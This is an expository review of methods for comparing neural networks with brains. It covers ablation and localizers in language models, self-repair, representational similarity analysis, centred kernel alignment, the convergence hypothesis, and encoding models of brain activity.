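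Ablating only 0.125% of the units, about 160 in a model of the size above, clearly reduced scores on three collections of language tests. The effect size (Cohen's d, a difference measured in standard deviations) was 0.8, compared with 0.1 for ablating random units. The models became much worse at judging whether a sentence is acceptable English and whether it is positive or negative, but their scores fell less on two tests of inference.

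The units also behaved like the brain's language network on new material. They responded most strongly to real sentences, less to scrambled words or to grammatical sentences with invented words, and least to unconnected non-words. They also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences, while random units showed a different pattern.

However, the ablated models could no longer do any task posed in words, whereas people with damage confined to the language areas can often still calculate, reason and work out what others believe. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that these models receive everything as language, so they can't answer a question if they can't process its wording. The location of the ablation may also have contributed, because a unit at the output of a block is one position in the residual stream, and deleting it removes whatever earlier blocks had added there,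 on any subject. But deleting random positions did little harm, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Reasoning and social cognition

Localizers for two other brain networks gave mixed results. The multiple demand network responds more to hard tasks than to easy ones, whatever the subject, and its localizer compares hard and easy arithmetic. The theory of mind network responds when people think about what someone else believes or wants. Its localizer compares ten stories about a character's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Both kinds of story involve something that no longer matches reality, but only the first requires thinking about a mind.

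AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the top 1% of units for each localizer in 10 models. Ablating a multiple demand network should hurt performance most on difficult maths questions, but this happened clearly in only three models. Four models showed the expected specialisation for theory of mind.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the test on 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with up to 90 billion weights. They compared removing the top 1% of units with removing random units and the units that the localizer ranked lowest. Removing the top units did not reduce scores significantly more than the comparisons did. On the main maths test, removing the lowest-ranked units did the most damage. On all three theory of mind tests, removing the arithmetic units reduced scores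 more than removing the theory of mind units. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the stimuli were too narrow, since the arithmetic was only addition and subtraction. These two localizers work well in people, but they did not identify the units that the tasks depend on in these models.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, had more success with a different way of choosing units. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and gave each unit in the feed-forward layers a score:

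score = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) × *g*

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the unit's activations for the two problems. The gradient, *g*, measures how much a small increase in the unit's activation would raise the model's preference for the first answer over the second. If a unit's activation were 3 for the first problem and 1 for the second, and *g* were 0.2, its score would be 0.4. This method, called attribution patching, gives a low score to units that respond strongly but hardly affect the answer. A localizer can pick out such units because it measures only the difference in activation.

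Han and colleagues applied it to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They grouped the tasks into four domains, each associated with a different brain network, and compared the top 0.1% of units for every pair of tasks. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. They then replaced the activations of one task's top units with those from the alternative problem and measured the effect on every other task.

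| Domain of the ablated units | Drop in accuracy, same domain | Drop in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

After this more selective ablation, the models made grammatical errors but mostly kept their ability to reason. This language result is much closer to the pattern in people with brain damage than the earlier one, in which the models lost all their abilities.

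This is the best evidence so far that language models develop specialised groups of units for different kinds of reasoning. The similarity to the brain is less certain. Many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so Han and colleagues assigned them to brain networks partly by judgement. The brain networks occupy particular areas, whereas in the models the units for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers. Even two tasks in the same domain had mostly different top units.

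The grouping might also come from vocabulary, since social problems mention people and physical ones mention objects. Han and colleagues used GPT-2 as a null model. This older model represents the meanings of such words but could not do the reasoning tasks. Its units separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. A direct control for similar wording also counted against the vocabulary explanation. But GPT-2 is also far smaller than the other models, so an early training checkpoint of one of them would have been a closer comparison.

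If the convergence is real, it is evidence about why brains specialise. One theory is that using a small set of neurons for each task saves energy. A language model saves no energy this way, so saving energy can't be necessary for specialisation. Han and colleagues suggest that keeping computations apart stops them from interfering with one another, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

### What a lesion shows

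Neuroscientists have long used lesions, or damage to part of a brain, to work out what that part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied this reasoning to the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether each game would still start.

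Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game. Each transistor is part of a simple component, such as a circuit that adds two digits, and does nothing specific to a game. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might still call one a "Donkey Kong transistor", but the lesion shows only that the game needs the transistor, not what the transistor does.

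Jonas and Kording note that they would have learned more from the lesions if the chip had performed a single operation over and over. Testing many tasks also helps. A broken adding circuit would probably stop unrelated games, whereas the units that Han's team ablated affected related tasks. This makes it less likely that general-purpose parts were mistaken for specialised ones, as in the Donkey Kong example, but it doesn't explain what operation the units perform.

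The opposite mistake is to assume that a unit must be important because it responds to something recognisable. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed a measure of selectivity from neuroscience to test this in image networks:

selectivity = (*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

A unit's selectivity compares its average activation for its preferred category with its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The researchers ablated units one by one and compared the damage with the units' selectivity. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In one that sorts small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage.

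*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirms that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but shows that it can greatly reduce accuracy on a few categories. Removing a unit selective for beds, for example, made a network much worse at recognising bedrooms and similar scenes. Averaging over hundreds of categories hides these losses. Selective units can therefore matter for recognising the things they respond to, at least in a network that already relies on them.

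Ablation can't show whether a network needs specialised units at all. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos changed the objective function to penalise selectivity during training. The networks did not need selective units to work well, and in some cases selectivity made them perform worse.

### Side effects and self-repair

Disabling a part of the brain can also exaggerate its role. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one song region disrupts the song at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues cite this result, from Otchy and colleagues (2015), as evidence that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals. An experimenter who used only the temporary method would conclude that the region is essential for singing. Recovery is also ambiguous,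 because other parts of a brain can often take over from a damaged one.

Language models can compensate too, and they do it immediately, without any change to their weights. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this by ablating individual attention heads. Each head adds something to the score of the correct next token, and they call the part it adds directly, without help from later components, its direct effect. The amount of self-repair is

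self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model make up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

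Some self-repair comes from the way a model rescales the residual stream. Before calculating its final scores, the model divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and everything left in the stream counts for more. If the correct token's score were 10 and the divisor fell by about 2%, this alone would raise the score by about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from units that normally cancel some of the head's output and have less to cancel once the head is gone.

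A small effect after ablation is weak evidence that an attention head does little. The effect also depends on the ablation method. Setting a head's output to zero can shrink the residual stream so much that the correct token's score rises, even when the head had been helping the model predict that token.

Researchers often check where a model stores a fact by editing the layer that seems to hold it. If the model's answer changes, the location appears to be right. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase and colleagues, explains why this check is incomplete. A successful edit doesn't show whether edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger, whether editing other layers could also change the answer, or whether another layer would have been a better place to edit. A fact retrieved in a middle layer still has to pass through the later ones, so editing a later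 layer could change the answer without changing the layer that retrieved the fact.

### Principles for inferring a mechanism

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for moving from results like these to a claim about a mechanism. All of them depend on a more basic one, that every conclusion is tied to how the researcher measured. Swapping activations between two inputs, for instance, can give different results depending on how the researcher altered the input and scored the output. The five principles are:

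1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as single units, circuits or whole populations, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still decode what an animal is doing after they exclude the individually selective neurons.
2. Distinguish information that a system contains from information that it uses.
3. Distinguish evidence that a part matters from evidence about what it does.
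4. Work out how the parts depend on one another.
5. Check what stays the same across conditions and networks, then reconsider the first choice. A circuit can keep the same algorithm during training while different components take over its steps.

The Donkey Kong transistor violates the third principle. Han's study satisfies the second but meets little of the third and fourth, because it shows which units matter for social reasoning but not what each one contributes.

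The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on how neuroscience and machine learning have adopted each other's aims, doubts that current methods can get much further. It defines a causal explanation as a prediction that remains true when someone intervenes. The drug L-DOPA relieves Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches, so a headache may predict relief. But treating the headache does not bring the Parkinson's symptoms back, because the drug works by raising dopamine. Finding causal relationships requires experiments on the parts of a system, and a large network has too many combinations of parts to test. In the worst case, the number of experiments needed to fully explain a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Twenty units have about a million subsets, and forty have about a trillion. Approximate explanations can be just as intractable.

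The essay adds that an intervention can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network, and that a simplified description can fit familiar data but fail on new data. Its conclusion applies to both fields. Neuroscientists keep using tools that have failed on fairly simple circuits, largely because they have nothing better. Vilas and colleagues argue that large brain-mapping projects were disappointing partly because a neural circuit rarely matches one step of a mental process.

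The worst case applies to someone who needs a complete account and has no idea where to start. A researcher with a few specific hypotheses may need only a few experiments, if each predicts a different result. Hu and colleagues give an example from Li and colleagues (2016), who studied mice that had to wait before making a movement. While a mouse waits, neurons in a frontal region on both sides of the brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, the two might hold backup copies, or each might depend on the other.

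Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side of the region, and that side's activity quickly returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either side can therefore maintain the plan, and the connection between them lets one restore the other. An experiment that silenced only one side and measured the animal's behaviour might have suggested that the region was unimportant.

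Rushing and Nanda used the same strategy to study self-repair. They ablated a head while holding all the later components fixed, then repeated the ablation but let the final division adjust. The difference between the results is that step's contribution to the repair. They had expected attention heads and feed-forward layers to do nearly all the repair, so the experiment worked only because they also tested a part that most researchers would have ignored.

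## Comparing representations by their pattern of similarities

Localizers and lesions deal with one brain or network at a time. Comparing two is harder because they have no units in common. Nobody can say which neuron in one person's visual cortex corresponds to a given neuron in another's, and a complete one-to-one match is impossible because people have different numbers of neurons. Matching a monkey's spikes with a person's voxels or a network's activations is harder still. Researchers can instead fit a regression that predicts one system's responses from the other's, or ignore individual units and compare which stimuli produce similar responses in each system.

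### Representational similarity analysis

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini turned the comparison of similarities into a general method in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), building on older work in psychology. In a made-up example, a researcher shows three pictures to an animal and to a network, and records three neurons in the animal and four units in the network.

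| Picture | Three neurons | Four units |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Dog | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| Cup | 3, 1, 2 | 4, 3, 1, 2 |

The researcher can't compare a row of three numbers with a row of four, but can compare the responses to any two pictures within the same system. A common measure of dissimilarity is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the two response patterns. It is 0 if the patterns rise and fall together exactly, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposites.

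| Pair | Dissimilarity in the animal | Dissimilarity in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cat and cup | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Dog and cup | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns of dissimilarities, which here gives 0.90. The number and order of the neurons no longer matter. With more pictures, researchers arrange the dissimilarities in a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix, which has one row and one column per picture.

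A correlation across only three pairs means little, but *n* pictures give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 92 pictures give 4,186. These pairs are not independent, because each picture appears in 91 of them. Researchers therefore test whether a correlation could be due to chance by shuffling the picture labels in one matrix many times and counting how often the shuffled matrix matches the other at least as well as the original did.

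### The same pictures in monkeys and people

*Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) applied the method to 92 photographs of faces, bodies, animals, plants and artificial objects. The study covered the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. The monkey data came from 674 neurons in two animals, recorded one cell at a time with electrodes. The human data came from fMRI scans of four people, and included the 316 voxels in each person that had responded most strongly to pictures in separate scanning runs.

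The two matrices correlated at 0.49, far higher than with shuffled labels. In both species, animate and inanimate things formed separate groups, and faces formed a tight group among the animate things, even though the animal faces looked very different from the human faces. The analysis used no information about these categories.

Shared categories could have produced the whole correlation, so the researchers repeated the analysis within categories. The correlation was still 0.51 among animate things and 0.20 among inanimate ones, but it was −0.05 among the twelve human faces. This may be due to a lack of data, since twelve pictures give only 66 pairs, but monkeys and people may also distinguish human faces differently. The two species' patterns of similarity differed most for an eggplant and the back of a head, the only two pictures that the human participants had called ambiguous.

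Simple visual features do not seem to explain the result. Kriegeskorte and colleagues analysed simplified versions of the pictures, including silhouettes and blurred copies, as well as a model of early visual processing, but none produced the same categories. The separation between animate and inanimate things was also much weaker in the human early visual cortex. These findings are good evidence that the two species organise objects in similar ways, but they don't show how either brain arrives at that organisation.

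### Centred kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers have the same matching problem when they train one network design twice, because a feature in unit 12 of one copy may be in unit 300 of the other, or spread over many units. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) credit neuroscience for their solution of comparing the similarities between inputs instead of matching units. The formula came from machine learning, where it was already called centred kernel alignment (CKA), and its simplest version is equivalent to a coefficient that Tucker published in 1951.

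For that version, the researcher subtracts each unit's average activation and then, for every pair of inputs *i* and *j*, multiplies each unit's two activations and adds up the products. This gives a similarity *K*ᵢⱼ in one layer and *L*ᵢⱼ in the other. The score is

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs, including each input with itself. The score is 1 if the two tables of similarities are proportional and 0 if the layers' activations are completely uncorrelated. Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it.

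Many earlier comparisons used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which also ignores any stretching of the activations that can be undone. This makes CCA too permissive. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any measure that ignores such stretching generally gives the same score whatever the layer represents.

They also proposed a simple test of similarity measures. If two copies of a network differ only in their random starting weights, each layer of one should be most similar to the corresponding layer of the other. Across ten copies of an image network, CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for versions of CCA. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well.

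CKA also helped reveal wasted layers. When Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper, more than half of its layers had nearly the same representation as the last one. They confirmed this with probes, whose accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. In another experiment, networks trained on two different collections of photographs had similar early layers but different later ones. Untrained networks, used as a null model, were much less similar.

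### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Two layers can correspond without being nearly identical. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues measured how much corresponding layers differ in *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020). They trained ten copies of an image network on the same photographs in the same order, changing only the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. Each copy classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of new photographs correctly.

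The researchers then compared the networks' dissimilarity matrices for 1,000 pictures. The matrices matched closely in the first layers, but by the last layer they shared only 44% of their variance (the square of their correlation). Training on entirely different photographs of the same categories had about the same effect as changing the seed. The lowest shared variance was 71% for a second network design and 62% for AlexNet, which neuroscientists often compare with the brain.

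The networks differed mostly in how they represented individual pictures within a category. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses to each category before comparing networks, the networks shared 88% of the variance. This fits the training objective, which rewards a network for separating cats from trucks but not for placing one cat closer to another. Agreement between the networks fell as training went on and their accuracy rose. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised the agreement in the last layer from 44% to about 65%.

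Other studies disagree about how large such differences are. *Visual perception of liquids* compared 100 networks trained from different starting weights and found very similar activity, with CKA scores close to 1 in the first layer. *Non-uniqueness Phenomenon of Object Representation in Modeling IT Cortex* concludes that networks with different starting weights mostly have non-equivalent representations. The two studies used different tasks and different measures. In Mehrer's networks, changing only the measure, from correlation-based dissimilarity to ordinary (Euclidean) distance, raised the last layer's agreement from 44% to 74%.

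A network may match brain data well or badly because of its random seed, so Mehrer and colleagues recommend that neuroscientists test a group of networks, as they would with experimental participants.

### The convergence hypothesis

Although copies of one network can differ this much, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs and training data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows of real objects on a cave wall.

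Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that models that did well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to one another than weaker models were. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. They found each image's nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, then scored the fraction of neighbours that the two lists shared. The score was higher for language models that predicted text better.

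The highest scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. With ten neighbours and 1,024 image–caption pairs, chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is well above chance, but it means the models share fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. They found that more detailed captions gave higher scores, which suggests that information missing from the captions accounts for some of the gap.

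They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument about a network that learns to tell things that occur close together in time from things that do not. Under ideal conditions, the similarity it assigns to *a* and *b* is

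similarity = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))] + constant

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together. If a spoon and a bowl occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.39. Now suppose that every event in the world has exactly one image and exactly one description. The probabilities are then the same for images as for text, so both networks learn the same similarities.

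The argument depends mostly on that assumption, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. A caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and no photograph fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models become aligned but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly because a probability distribution over events is not a representation and so can't be what representations converge on. Models might also align because people both wrote the captions and took the photographs, or because AI researchers' shared preferences push their models in the same direction, a possibility Huh and colleagues concede.

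### Tests of convergence

The most direct challenge is that the scores can rise with the size of a model even when the representations are no more similar. If two layers contain independent random numbers, and each has as many units as there are inputs, their expected CKA is about 0.5, and it rises further as the layers get wider. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. This is the same multiple-comparisons problem that produced the dead salmon result.

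Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both problems by shuffling the pairing between images and captions and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. With a threshold *t* that about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

calibrated score = (observed score − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

or zero if the observed score is below *t*. An observed score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 would become 0.2.

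Gröger and colleagues recalculated the scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Their result leaves Huh's main evidence intact, because that evidence was about shared neighbours, but it supports a weaker claim than convergence on a shared model of reality.

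The correction may have removed a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that taking the maximum over layers raises the chance level by an amount that depends on the models, and that subtracting this chance level can reverse the result. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from the features of each model separately, so it was not evidence about how well the models matched. When they compared only middle layers or only last layers, the trend kept its original direction. They consider it an open question whether models converge on overall distances.

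Shared neighbours are also hard to interpret. *Back into Plato's Cave*, by Koepke and colleagues, reported that the overlap collapses when the collection of images grows but the number of neighbours stays fixed. Among 1,000 images, the ten nearest to a photograph of a dog might be other animals, but among a million they might all be dogs of the same breed in similar poses. Koepke and colleagues inferred that models share only a coarse structure. Shi and colleagues found that the overlap stayed fairly stable if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. The collapse is therefore at least partly due to the test becoming more demanding, though the results also fit the idea that models agree more on broad groupings than on fine ones.

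*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues for agreement on a larger scale using minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. But every such tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues calculated that these links make up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models, so most of this evidence repeats the evidence from nearest neighbours.

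*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies the hypothesis to brains. If larger and better-trained models approach a true picture of reality, and brains contain it too, then size, competence and training on several kinds of data should all correlate with a closer match to brain activity. This is a useful prediction, but confirming it wouldn't prove the hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that a regression from many units to brain data can score well even if the model isn't especially brain-like, which gives wide models an advantage.

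*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is overwhelming evidence that models converge, including with the human brain, but that nobody agrees on what they converge to. There is strong evidence that capable models share some structure, but much weaker evidence that they share a complete map of similarities, or that this map reflects reality rather than common training data.

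### Dominant dimensions and different computations

Part of the disagreement arises because each measure emphasises different parts of a representation. CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose that two layers each vary along 100 directions, one of which has 100 times as much variance as each of the others. If the layers share only that direction and the other 99 are completely unrelated, then

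CKA = 100² / (100² + 99 × 1²) ≈ 0.99

although the shared direction accounts for only about half of each layer's variance. An outlier, such as a single input with enormous activations, can create a direction like this on its own. Kornblith and colleagues regard the weighting as an advantage, because large directions tend to be consistent between networks and useful for tasks. In one of their layers, with 64 units, the two networks shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of categories they had learned. A high CKA score can therefore hide differences in everything else that a layer represents.

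Measures based on neighbours have the opposite weakness, because stretching all the large distances leaves every list of neighbours unchanged but can lower CKA. A model can therefore look more brain-like than another model on one measure and less brain-like on a different one. Gröger and colleagues cite Soni and colleagues (2024), who found that the choice of measure can greatly change which models appear to match the brain best.

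Two systems can score high on every measure and still perform different computations. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that wrongly inferring shared computation from high scores could explain some of the contradictory results from comparing primate vision with deep networks. For example, if every animal in a set of pictures is furry and every object is smooth, a brain that recognises animals by shape and a network that detects fur could produce almost the same matrix. Two networks can also compute the same outputs and have different matrices. An engineer can stretch a layer's activations, changing the distances between its responses to different inputs, and then adjust the next layer's weights to undo the stretching without changing the network's behaviour.

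### Better comparisons

Some of these problems have statistical remedies. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a version of CKA that removes the inflation caused by having many units and few inputs. Gröger's calibration gives very similar results and also works for other measures, but given Shi's objection, researchers should report scores for fixed layers as well as the maximum. Shi and colleagues also show why studies need to state how many inputs and neighbours they use. Using several seeds, as Mehrer and colleagues recommend, shows whether two designs differ more than two copies of the same design do.

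If animal shape and fur always occur together in the pictures, these corrections cannot separate their effects. Researchers need pictures for which the two explanations predict different similarities, such as a hairless cat and a furry cushion. If the network groups the cushion with the animals and the brain does not, the original match was misleading.

Researchers can also test whether one network can use another's representation. In model stitching, which Huh and colleagues trace to a 2015 study by Lenc and Vedaldi, they feed the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another through a simple trained connection. Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained on photographs of objects to one trained on photographs of places, and the combination still worked well. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls stitching a rigorous test of whether representations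 are interchangeable. Stitching tests function more directly than a similarity score does, but the trained connection may contribute to the combined network's performance, and the early layers could still have reached a compatible result in a different way.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a stronger version of the convergence hypothesis would need this sort of evidence about what representations do within the whole system. Stitching usually has no equivalent for brains, so most comparisons with them still rely on the similarity of responses.

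## Networks that predict brain activity

Similarity matrices let researchers compare a brain with a network without matching neurons to units. An encoding model instead uses regression to predict each neuron's or voxel's response from a weighted sum of the network's activations. Some networks predict these responses so well that researchers have called them brain-like. Other researchers have found that good predictions can have much simpler causes, such as the number of words in a sentence.

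### From activations to predicted responses

The researcher shows the same stimuli, such as photographs or sentences, to a person or animal and to a network, and records the response of each neuron or voxel and the activation of every unit in a chosen layer. A separate regression for each neuron or voxel then finds the weights that best predict its response from the activations. The prediction is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, as in a linear probe, but it gives the size of a response instead of a category.

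Ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. This is risky when there are more units than stimuli. A layer of GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, has 1,600 units, but one widely used fMRI experiment has only 384 sentences. With that many weights, a regression can fit all 384 responses exactly, including the noise, and then predict new responses badly. Most researchers therefore use ridge regression, which minimises

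sum of squared errors + *λ* × sum of squared weights

A larger *λ* keeps the weights closer to zero. Researchers choose it by trying several values on part of the training data.

The model then has to predict responses that played no part in the fitting. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the stimuli into five parts, fits the regression to four of them, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set once. One common score is

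*R*² = 1 − (model's mean squared error / mean squared error of a constant guess)

where the constant guess is the average response in the training data. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the model gives an error of 6, *R*² is 0.4. A model that does worse than the average gets a negative score.

Even a perfect model would score below 1, because a neuron responds slightly differently each time an animal sees the same picture. To measure this noise, researchers show some stimuli many times and correlate the average response across half of the repetitions with the average across the other half. This gives a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a model can be expected to reach. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), which compares 162 models, reports median ceilings of 0.71 and 0.83 for the neurons of two monkeys. Researchers often divide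 a model's score by the ceiling. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.6 with the responses and the ceiling is 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.75. The model then explains 36% of the variance in the raw data (0.6 squared) and 56% of the explainable variance (0.75 squared).

### Predicting vision and language

In an influential test of this kind, published in 2014, Yamins and colleagues used a network trained only to categorise objects to predict recordings from electrodes in the visual cortex of macaques. The best combination of units accounted for roughly half of the variance in the responses to images, according to *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review of such comparisons. This match did not come from training the network on brain data.

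Brain-Score, which Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, ranks image networks by tests like this one. Seminar slides from EPFL (2025) describe such a benchmark. A model receives the images from a past experiment and gets a score for how well it predicts responses in each of four visual areas: V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). It also gets a behaviour score, which depends on both its accuracy and whether the images that are hard for it are also hard for primates.

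In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues extended the approach to language by testing 43 models on three datasets. In the first, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner; in the second, five people read single sentences while electrodes recorded from the surface of the brain; and in the third, five people listened to stories in a scanner. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) summarise the main results in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. GPT2-XL predicted the brain best and accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting the brain. Transformers with random weights also did surprisingly well.

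Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain also predicts upcoming words as it understands language. They took the result from models with random weights as a sign that the transformer design itself favours brain-like computation.

### Explanations of a good fit

A network may score highly because it performs the same computation as the brain, which would be the most interesting explanation. The two may instead represent the same information about the stimulus but obtain it in different ways, or the score may come from a flaw in the test.

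A network can predict brain activity well because it shares information with the brain, even when their computations are obviously different. Conwell et al. (2024), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, used image models and language models to predict activity in the visual cortex of four people and six macaques, who had all seen the same 1,000 captioned photographs. Language models predicted activity in both species, and the overall pattern of results was very similar between them. Macaques can't read captions, so a shared way of processing language can't explain the fit. Conwell et al. attribute it to the structure of the visible world, which people's descriptions also reflect.

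*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) offers a similar explanation for language. To predict the next word, a model has to discover features of words and sentences that are useful for many other tasks. If the brain uses some of those features, the model will fit brain data whether or not the brain is predicting anything.

A test in three languages also counts against prediction as the main explanation. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) used transformers to predict fMRI responses to stories in Mandarin, English and French. The models worked in all three languages, but the layers' brain scores did not follow the same pattern as either surprisal (how unexpected each word is) or a measure of how far each layer compresses its information. A stable correspondence between word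 meanings in the model and in the brain could explain the fit without surprisal or compression.

The regression can also hide differences between the network and the brain. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain* reports that a network layer's category-selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting brain areas selective for faces, bodies and places. Researchers tested this by predicting those areas once from only the selective units and once from the layer's remaining units. An encoding model can therefore predict the fusiform face area without relying on face-selective units.

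### Shuffled training and test data

A more basic problem with the 2021 language results is that Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so one sentence from a passage could be in the training set and the next in the test set. Brain responses recorded close together resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to the stimuli. A model can therefore score well just by having similar activations for neighbouring sentences.

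Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a model that does only this. It has one unit per sentence, and each unit also responds weakly to nearby sentences in the same passage. For two passages of two sentences each, the activations might be:

| Sentence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A, first | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
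| Passage A, second | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage B, first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Passage B, second | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The model contains no information about the words, but with shuffled data it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both experiments in the passage dataset. It also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. On the story dataset, its *R*² was more than 100 times GPT2-XL's.

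The solution is to hold out whole passages. The neighbour model then scores zero, because its units for one passage carry no information about another. GPT2-XL's score also falls, and its middle layers predict the brain best, whereas its early and late layers did so with shuffled data. Across layers, scores from the two kinds of test had a correlation of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. The choice of test data can thus reverse a conclusion about which part of a model most resembles the brain.

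Hadidi and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 45 models, many of them from the 2021 study. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories for testing, models that were better at predicting the next word were no longer reliably better at predicting brain activity. A correlation remained only when they included much simpler models that give each word one fixed vector and ignore context.

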